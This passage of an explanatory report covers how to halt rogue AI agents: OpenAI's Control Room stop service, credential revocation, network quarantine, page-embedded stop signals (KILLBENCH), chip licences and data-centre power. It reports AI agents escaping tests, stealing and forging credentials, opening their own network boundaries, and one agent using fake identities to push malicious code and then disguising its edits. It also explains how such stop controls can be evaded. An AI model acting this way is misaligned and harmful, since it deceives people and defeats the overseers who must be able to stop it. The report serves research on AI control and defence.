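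OpenAI has a separate 30-minute target for issuing an alert after the monitors find something worrying. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the first sign. That is far better than eight days, but an AI model crossed Booz Allen's test network in 16 minutes.

The rule still depends on staff to order the pause. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not answer. Until that works, the rule works only if the night shift follows it, and the staff who must order the pause may know that it will interrupt an expensive experiment.

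In August, the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra models, it covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which a smaller developer may find hard to afford.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had to work out which tests the activity came from before they could stop them. The company announced a system for this on 9 November. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, it describes a central service that tracks and stops work across its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the steps:

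1. A researcher's program registers a new job with Control Room and links it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the program wants output from a model, it sends the identifier with its request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on its chips.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces the output.
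5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The engine then refuses the job's further requests.

An agent needs new output from its model to plan each step, so it cannot plan further once the engine rejects its requests. The researcher's program may keep running and sending requests, but it will receive no output.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because research programs are numerous and change constantly, while engines are fewer and more uniform (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A robot's emergency stop is wired to bypass the computer that plans its movements for the same reason that the check sits outside the research program: a faulty or hijacked program cannot ignore a refusal that happens somewhere else. But the check is still software, so an agent with administrator control of the engines' own computers might be able to remove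 it. The agents in July gained that level of control over a research cluster.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from caching, in which a system reuses a recent answer for a short time instead of checking again. Caching means Control Room doesn't have to process every request afresh, but an engine may keep acting on a permission that has just ended. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

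Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or an average of 2.7 a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The table applies that rate to each delay to estimate roughly how much an agent could do in that time.

| Delay | Actions at the average rate in July |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, Control Room's maximum | 1 or 2 |
| 30 minutes, the limit for identifying a false alarm | About 80 |
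| 5 hours 34 minutes, from OpenAI's alert on 19 July to its first attempt to stop the runs | About 900 |

The agents probably worked in bursts, so the real number in any 35 seconds could be much higher. Even so, the time people take to decide matters far more than those 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the 35 seconds begin only when the order reaches Control Room. It also says OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

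Control Room is also fail-safe. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports. An attacker can therefore halt OpenAI's research by disabling Control Room, but cannot free an agent that way. This is sensible for research, which can wait, but would not suit a model that helps run a hospital ward.

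### What a stop order does not reach

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not the models its customers use. Raj reports that OpenAI serves those models from more centralised computers, which already have their own tools for taking a model down. If a customer's agent attacked the chemical plant, OpenAI would have to use those tools or close the customer's account, and the 35-second figure would not apply.

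A stop order also applies to only one job. In July, agents in separate test runs shared stolen credentials and methods, so stopping one run would have left the others with what it had found. Responders need to be able to stop a group of jobs together, such as every run of the same test. OpenAI was developing tools for this in August.

If someone copies a model's files to other computers, the engine there does not have to check with Control Room, so only some other control, such as a chip that needs a licence to keep working, could stop the copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems in general run across many computers, so they cannot be shut down by unplugging one machine.

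Finally, stopping the model prevents new ideas, but a program that an agent has already started can keep running, just as the vessel's controller keeps following a bad set point. A script that raised the set point every ten minutes would continue even if the model were stopped completely. OpenAI's responders had to deal with such remnants in the first hours of 20 July, when they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

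### Cancelling logins and closing the network

Defenders can also cut off the logins and connections that an agent uses. Both measures work against an agent whose model the defenders do not control. Hugging Face had to rely on them because it could not switch off OpenAI's models.

| Measure | What defenders must know first | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the model's output | Who runs the model, and which jobs or accounts the agent uses | Programs already started, and copies of the model elsewhere |
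| Cancelling credentials | Which logins the agent holds, and who issued them | Access through logins that nobody has found or that the agent can create |
| Disconnecting the network | Which routes lead out of the affected computers | Activity on both sides of the cut |

Cancelling a login shuts out whoever is using it and leaves everyone else working, but the defenders have to find every login the agent holds. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that belonged to other people and were exposed on the internet. It posted them to the message board for the other agents. OpenAI could not have cancelled these logins, because Hugging Face had issued them.

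Some credentials keep working after they are cancelled. A service may accept any digital pass that has the right signature and has not expired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled. On 9 July, agents obtained passes that were valid for a year. An attacker who steals the signing key can make new passes at will. Agents did this on 13 July, and on 19 July agents in a separate test found key material left behind by the earlier agents and did the same. The defenders had to replace the key, because the agents could have made new passes as fast as the forged ones were cancelled.

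Network quarantine does not require identifying the logins. On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research jobs, including legitimate ones. It then restored access gradually, starting with a more limited and secure way to run code.

Quarantine can fail if the agent can change its own network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created new openings that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to prevent research jobs from changing their own network boundaries. A plant should add the same controls, and the most reliable way to cut off a system is a cable that someone can unplug.

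Disconnecting the computers an AI system runs on may also leave its programs running elsewhere. The agents had taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Disconnecting OpenAI's research computers would have stopped the agents from controlling that application, but any program they had left there could have kept running. Modal or its customer would have had to stop it.

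For these reasons, if no one's safety depends on the network, it makes sense to close it first, then cancel the logins, and then search for whatever remains.

Companies also sell products for stopping agents. The Indian Express names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike as firms that have developed kill switches or similar controls. For now, buyers have only the vendors' claims about what these products can do. A buyer could test a product by starting a harmless agent, giving it two logins and a background program, and timing how long the product takes to stop the agent and the program and block both logins.

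Since July, OpenAI has also tried to limit its agents' access, so that there is less to cut off. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, argues that developers should train their most advanced models with no live internet access. OpenAI tests this isolation by having teams of its own strongest models try to break out.

### The UK institute's incident

AISI had its own incident in the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion and stopped its agents much faster. It had deliberately given the agents internet access for a cyber test, so they did not have to escape to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

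On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Their job was easier than that of OpenAI's responders because there was only one small test and the team knew exactly what it was running. But the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, so detection again took far longer than the response.

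The fast shutdown did not prevent the most serious action. An agent had tried to add malicious code to an open-source project that other people use in their own software. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

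The maintainer who stopped the attack was outside AISI and had no part in its containment plan. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A busier maintainer might have accepted the code, and ending the runs would not then have removed it from computers where it was already installed.

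One agent left behind accounts and instructions online, and later agents in the same test found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove the material. AISI has since begun to add monitoring that can block an action outside the test while the agent is still attempting it.

### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

The maintainer had no way to switch off the agent. Website owners also cannot switch off an unknown agent that visits their site, but the agent has to read their pages to use them. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) therefore investigate whether text placed on a page can make an agent stop. They call this an external kill switch, and their benchmark for it is KILLBENCH.

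The 2026 version has 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, harassing people and looking for weaknesses in websites. It also has 250 harmless tasks, to measure how much legitimate work a signal disrupts. The researchers put the stop signal on the second page the agent visits and record whether the agent halts at once, partway through, or not until it completes the task.

The tests used four kinds of signal. The first three were a direct instruction to stop, a string of characters optimised by computer to trigger a refusal, and a notice warning that the activity is illegal. For the fourth, a learning program searched for hidden text that would lead the agent to conclude by itself that its task was wrong. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen model with its safety training removed.

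Some agents refuse a harmful task before they see any signal, so the researchers leave those out of their main measure:

**conditional halt rate = share that halt at the signal / (1 − share that refuse beforehand)**

In an invented example, 40 of 100 agents with harmful tasks refuse at the start, 30 halt as soon as they read the signal, 12 halt later and 18 finish. The conditional halt rate is the share of agents that halt at the signal among those that did not refuse at the start, or 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 50%. A second measure, the cost per kill, divides the drop in the success rate on harmless tasks by the share of all agents with harmful tasks that halt at the signal. If the signal cuts that success rate from 60% to 15%, the cost per kill is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. The website would lose 1.5 percentage points of harmless work for each percentage point of harmful activity that the signal halted.

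In the tests, how often the signals stopped an agent depended strongly on the model, and even with the same model a signal worked only some of the time. All four signals also stopped harmless agents. Lee and colleagues explain that a direct command, for example, requires the agent to obey, not to judge whether its task is legitimate, so it stops a shopping assistant as readily as an agent that is stealing.

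The results are also an upper limit, because the researchers made sure that every agent that reached the second page read the signal. A real agent might never open the right page, or might process it in a way that drops the hidden text. The person running an agent can also tell it in advance to ignore these signals, and one of the benchmark's four set-ups includes such an instruction. The benchmark covers agents that browse websites, so it provides no evidence about agents that send commands to industrial controllers.

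A written stop signal could still be useful where no legitimate agent should be, such as in a decoy file on a plant's control network. A false trigger there would do little harm, and the file could also alert staff when opened. But the signal works only if the agent obeys it, so the owner should still cancel the agent's login.

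## What can limits built into AI chips and servers do during an attack?

A limit built into AI chips could stop even a copied model that OpenAI's Control Room cannot reach, because the copy needs chips wherever it runs. But the limits in today's AI servers mainly protect the hardware from damage, and an AI system can attack other computers without reaching any of those limits. Researchers have designed chips that would stop computing unless an authority kept renewing a licence. Licences that lasted for days would stop the chips too late for most attacks, but if they lasted only minutes, a fault at the licensing authority could halt thousands of chips.

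### Limits that protect the hardware

Suppose an intruder takes over an AI server and switches off its fans. Sensors inside each AI chip measure its temperature, and above a set limit the chip slows down to produce less heat (thermal throttling). If the temperature keeps rising, the chip shuts down at a second, higher limit.

A power cap limits how much electricity a chip may draw. An administrator sets the cap with ordinary software, and the chip's firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device) enforces it. In an invented example, a rack holds 32 chips capped at 500 watts each, or 16 kilowatts in total, on a circuit rated for 20 kilowatts. An intruder with administrator control raises the caps to 700 watts. If the chips then draw the full 22.4 kilowatts, a breaker trips to protect the wiring, and the whole rack goes offline.

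Firmware also needs protection, because a server cannot start without it. If an intruder erases it, a technician may have to repair the machine by hand. At 30 minutes each, repairing 2,000 servers would take 1,000 hours. Some servers check the firmware's digital signature when they start. If the check fails, they load a recovery copy from memory that the operating system cannot change.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, a widely used AI chip. According to the brief, a separate component authenticates the firmware before the chip can start. The component also blocks older versions of the firmware, which may be genuine but contain weaknesses that Nvidia has since fixed.

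| Protection | Does it work without the operating system? | Damage it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal throttling | Yes | Errors and wear from overheating |
| Thermal shutdown | Yes | Permanent heat damage to the chip |
| Power cap | Yes, once an administrator has set it | Overloaded circuits and the loss of a whole rack |
| Signed firmware with a recovery copy | Yes | Servers that cannot start, or that start with an intruder's code |

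An agent that uses a server to attack the chemical plant triggers none of these protections, because its work heats the chips no more than any other job. A defender could slow the agent by lowering the power cap, but the agent would keep running. Chips use power more efficiently at lower speeds, so halving a chip's power usually reduces its speed by less than half.

### How an operating licence would stop a chip

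In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on each data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from computing unless it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compares this licence to the ones that unlock paid software.

Petrie's paper works out a simple version in detail. The authority signs each licence with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The licence then goes through four stages:

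1. **Issue.** The owner sends the authority the chip's identity number. The authority returns a small signed file that names the chip, allows it a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that time its work) and carries a licence number.
2. **Check.** The chip confirms that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It records the number so that the owner cannot use the licence twice.
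3. **Expiry.** The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles a second would use up in about seven days.
4. **Refusal.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If the authority has refused to issue one, the chip does no more computing.

The chip stops when its licence expires, not when the authority sends a command, because whoever holds the chip could block a command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Expiry is fail-safe, and it works without an internet connection because the owner can carry licences to the chip on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the arrangement a "controllable pause button".

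A data centre operator who is willing to help can shut down the servers or cut the building's power supply much sooner than a licence expires. The licence matters when the operator is unknown, unwilling or locked out of its own systems. Each licence is for one chip, so the authority has to know which chips the attacking AI is using or else refuse licences to many innocent users as well.

A licence checked by firmware is also vulnerable to someone who can physically alter the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security blocks into each chip. Each block checks for its own licence and controls a small but essential step, such as routing data in the right direction. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of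 the transistors in an H100.

### How long an attack would continue

Suppose each licence lasts for a time T, the authority cannot revoke it early, and the chip holds no spare licences. If an attack is equally likely to begin at any point in the licence period, the time left before expiry is between zero and T, and T/2 on average.

This assumes that the authority refuses the next renewal. If nobody has noticed the attack by then, the chip renews and keeps running. The average time until the chip stops is therefore the time to detect the attack and decide what to do, plus T/2. The table uses the invented times from the chemical plant example, 12 minutes for detection and 15 for the decision. The last column uses the average rate of 2.7 actions a minute from the Hugging Face intrusion.

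| Licence length | Average wait for expiry (T/2) | Average total, with 27 minutes to detect and decide | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 3.5 days | About 3.5 days | About 14,000 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 57 minutes | About 150 |
| One minute | 30 seconds | 27.5 minutes | About 75 |

Shortening the licence period from seven days to one hour saves about three and a half days. Shortening it further to one minute saves only another half hour, because people are then the main source of delay.

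Each licence that an owner has saved up would add a full period. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

### What short licences cost when the server fails

A chip also stops if it cannot renew its licence because the authority's server has failed. If the outage lasts for a time D and the chips renew at evenly spread moments, the average time each chip loses is:

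**D² / 2T if the outage is shorter than the licence, or D − T/2 if it is longer**

In the first case, only a fraction D/T of the chips reach expiry during the outage, and those lose D/2 of running time on average. In the second, every chip stops, after running for T/2 on average. The next table uses invented numbers, because no operator has published outage figures for such a system. It shows a four-hour outage for 10,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour.

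| Licence length | Chips that stop | Average time lost per chip | Lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.4% | 3 minutes | About $950 |
| One hour | All | 3 hours 30 minutes | $70,000 |
| One minute | All | Almost 4 hours | About $80,000 |

The first row probably understates the loss, since a training job spread across thousands of chips may halt when a few of them do. The operator could avoid this by renewing each seven-day licence halfway through, so that every chip has at least three and a half days left. But any reserve that keeps chips running through an outage also gives an attacker more time. In this case, a refusal would take seven days on average to stop a chip, twice as long as before.

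In a 2025 design, Petrie recommends licences that stay valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communication by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. That is sensible for disabling a stolen chip, but the licences would expire far too late to stop an attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory.

Very short licences would also need a different kind of check. In the firmware design, the chip records each licence in permanent memory, which may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last almost two years with weekly licences but less than two hours with one-minute licences. Petrie suggests that the chip instead send a new random number with each request and accept only a reply signed for that number. The chip then needs no permanent record, but it depends on replies arriving quickly.

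### Limits on connections between chips

Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips so that only approved chips can join a cluster. A regulator could then limit how many chips work together.

This limit could prevent someone from using stolen chips to train a powerful new model. It would do much less against a trained model, which needs far fewer chips to run. If an agent needs eight chips and the limit is 64, eight copies of the agent could run within the limit. A strict limit would also interrupt legitimate training, so it is better suited to preventing a future danger than to containing an attack under way.

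### Checking where a chip is

The easiest way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer at a known place sends a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Somebody could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. Petrie and colleagues say the result is usually accurate only to the level of a country. The check works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret identity key to another machine.

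In a stricter version, the chip would restrict its own operation unless it could confirm that it was in a permitted area. That could disable smuggled chips, but it would not affect an agent running in an approved data centre.

Nvidia can already help locate chips in data centres it sells to, using its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on the server reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates the chips' location partly from network delays. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* explains that the software also checks the chips' firmware against signed reference records.

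Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, can't disable a chip or change how it behaves, and customers could decline to install it (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the US, but gave no deadline. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

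### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a more general system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could report on the chip's work without revealing the details, or block work that breaks a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit, which nobody could trigger remotely, would wipe the secret keys and could disable the chip permanently.

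The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could set rules that limit the computing power for a training run, require a licence for certain work, or confine a model to approved chips. When a licence expired, the chip could fall back on a basic set of permitted tasks instead of stopping. That would suit a data centre that serves a hospital, as long as an attacking AI could not carry out its attack using only those tasks.

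New rules would take time to reach the chips. Under the proposal, each chip would have to install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working. With a three-month interval, a new rule would take about six weeks on average to reach a chip whose owner delayed updates for as long as possible. Authorities could shorten the interval, but they would have to do so before the attack.

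FlexHEGs would also have difficulty detecting an attack. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for weaknesses in a computer system cannot determine whether its user means to repair or exploit them. The computation may be the same in both cases. A flexHEG could still enforce a decision that people had already made, such as withdrawing one customer's licence.

### How much of this exists

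CNAS estimated in 2024 that adequate hardware security for licences would take leading companies 18 months to four years. Petrie thought a firmware version for chips already in use could be ready within a year. Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's training chips contain secure cryptographic modules, and in November 2023 researchers showed that an Intel processor's security module could restrict the use of an AI model (CNAS, 2024).

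| Measure | State in late 2026 | Can it stop an attacking AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal limits, power caps and signed firmware | In shipped products | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips | No, but it can help find the chips |
| Operating licences for AI chips | Designs, with some parts in shipped chips | Yes, at expiry |
| Limits on connections between chips | Proposal | Only if the AI needs a large cluster |
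| Embedded security blocks and flexHEGs | Designs | Yes, if the authority withholds a licence |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of hardware-based monitoring and restriction of AI computing as "low", meaning that even working prototypes are lacking. It rates the readiness of data-centre controls as "high". For the next few years, defenders will therefore depend on people who can shut down servers on site.

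### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Supporters of licences mostly want them for enforcing export controls. A smuggled chip would be useless once its last licence expired, so governments would have less need for broad export bans. CNAS also argues that having the mechanism in place would let authorities respond quickly to new dangers, even if they had never used it before. CNAS (2024) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a good built-in control. This module in iPhones and MacBooks helps deter theft by letting only legitimate system software run.

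Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, after China's internet regulator questioned the company about its H20 chips. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports the denial by David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

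Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a weakness because hostile actors could learn to use it. Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia would rather offer software that customers choose to install and can control. The company also says its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a shutdown could endanger people.

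Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but the danger it describes is real. Someone who stole the licensing key could keep any chip running, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips. An operating licence need not be a secret backdoor, however, since engineers could publish the design and the chip would hold only a public key. CNAS also wants licences mainly on data-centre chips, which would exempt most of the machines on Nvidia's list, although a hospital or car company may depend on a data centre too.

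Petrie would require several regulators to sign each licence, to guard against the theft of a key. The table shows the effect if a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any one key and each signer is offline 1% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge licences | Share of time when chips cannot renew | Signers who must refuse to stop a chip |
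|---|---|---|---|
| One signer's | 1% | 1% | One |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | Two |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% | One |

Requiring two signatures out of three reduces both risks, and no single government could shut down another country's chips. But two authorities would have to agree to refuse a licence during an attack, which adds to the delay. If all three used the same flawed signing software, one intrusion could compromise them all. Extra signers also wouldn't fix a fault in the chip itself.

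### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would not require a kill switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

The Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from the law taking effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the term includes "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could hide missing chips if they knew when inspectors were coming.

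The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

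On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The bill would make smuggled chips easier to find, but the authorities would still need another way to stop them. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, so stricter requirements could follow.

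### Which attackers would escape

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's own test environment. If OpenAI's chips had needed licences, the company would presumably have had them, and the agents could have kept working until someone noticed and refused to renew the licences. A criminal who rented approved chips from a cloud company under a false name could do the same. Fleet Intelligence might locate those chips without revealing who was using them.

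Petrie's 2025 design is meant mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. Altering that many by hand would take an extreme amount of work. An attacker who only wants to run a trained model might need to unlock just a few, so the work would be a much weaker obstacle.

Older chips would also be unaffected by the licensing system unless their owners installed new firmware. New chips take years to design and longer to replace the ones in use. A country that can make its own advanced chips could build them without the licensing system.

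Consumer hardware is another gap. O'Gara and colleagues describe customers who bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A smaller model may need only one such chip, and even such a model could threaten a utility with poorly protected controllers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but accept that this may be impossible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread to those computers.

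## Can the electricity to an AI data centre be cut in time?

Chips that stop working without a licence are still only designs, but every AI system already depends on electricity. Staff inside a data centre can often cut the power within seconds. Cutting the grid connection from outside takes much longer to stop the AI, because backup batteries and generators keep the computers running. The law may cause further delay. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 28 October 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

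### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre through a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (a bank of switches and circuit breakers) distributes the power around the building. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over as soon as the grid voltage drops, to the racks that hold the servers.

NERC, the grid reliability body, describes the main types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some buildings have central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others have units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the server racks. A third type uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine starts.

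| Part of the supply | What happens when the grid supply stops | How long it can keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility line and transformers | They go dead | Not at all |
| Switchgear | It disconnects the grid and connects the generators | It stores no energy |
| Batteries or flywheel | They take over at once | Usually minutes for batteries, seconds for a flywheel |
| Diesel generators | They normally start within a minute | Until the fuel runs out, often a day or more |
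| On-site gas plant | It may carry on as before | As long as gas arrives |
| Racks | The servers keep working | A few minutes more if the racks have their own batteries |

Suppose a data centre uses 40 MW and stores enough diesel for 48 hours. Diesel generators burn roughly 270 litres for each megawatt-hour, so the data centre would need 10,800 litres an hour and a store of about 520,000 litres. If the utility cut the line and police stopped the fuel tankers, an AI system inside could still work for two days. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, it could take about 7,800 actions in that time.

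Some sites depend much less on the grid. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion of its Colossus data centre. To stop computers that run on such turbines, somebody would have to shut down the turbines or cut off their gas supply.

In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, which left more grid electricity for air conditioning (Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The measure made sense only because the generators would keep the computers working.

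### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Grid operators have recorded three such events in northern Virginia since 2024, all accidental.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's breakers repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many data centres had controls that count such dips and switch to backup power after three within a minute. NERC found that about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, largely because these controls require staff to switch the building back by hand. The demand came from about 60 connection points of 2 to 85 MW each, according to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*.

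A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave a figure of 1,800 MW in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's record and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. The line's protection worked correctly and isolated each fault within two or three cycles, or about a twentieth of a second. Data centres using 2,970 MW nevertheless switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM and Dominion put the total at roughly 3,800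 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The owners reconnected their data centres to the grid within 30 minutes.

In the 2024 event, the data centres disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by utility equipment. A deliberate cut could last for days, which would strain their fuel supplies far more. But the events show that backup systems can take over at dozens of sites at once, and in 2024 they carried most of the demand for hours.

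### Why a sudden cut can endanger other people's supply

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the turbines briefly deliver more power than the grid draws, so the generators spin faster and the frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in the US. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

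In the first moments, before any power station has reduced its output, the frequency rises at this rate:

**rise per second = lost demand × normal frequency / (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)**

Suppose a data centre using 1 gigawatt disconnects from a large grid whose machines store 2,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency rises by 1 × 60 / 4,000 = 0.015 Hz per second, which leaves plenty of time to reduce generation. On a small, isolated grid with 40 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 0.75 Hz per second. If the generators there disconnect at 61.5 Hz to protect themselves, they will do so after two seconds. The surplus may then turn into a shortage and cause a blackout, which can kill people, as the Iberian one did. (The figures for both grids are invented.)

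Virginia belongs to a very large grid. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz in the 2024 event and 60.092 Hz in the 2026 event. In the 2026 event, total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. The rules allow 30. Operators also had to lower the voltage by switching equipment on the lines.

PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level in the 2024 event, so Data Center Dynamics' headline, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*, is more alarming than NERC's findings support. But Power Magazine objects that in 2026 the power stations had to absorb a shock caused by the data centres' own settings. Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that the events are also getting larger and that NERC has reviewed a similar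 one in Texas.

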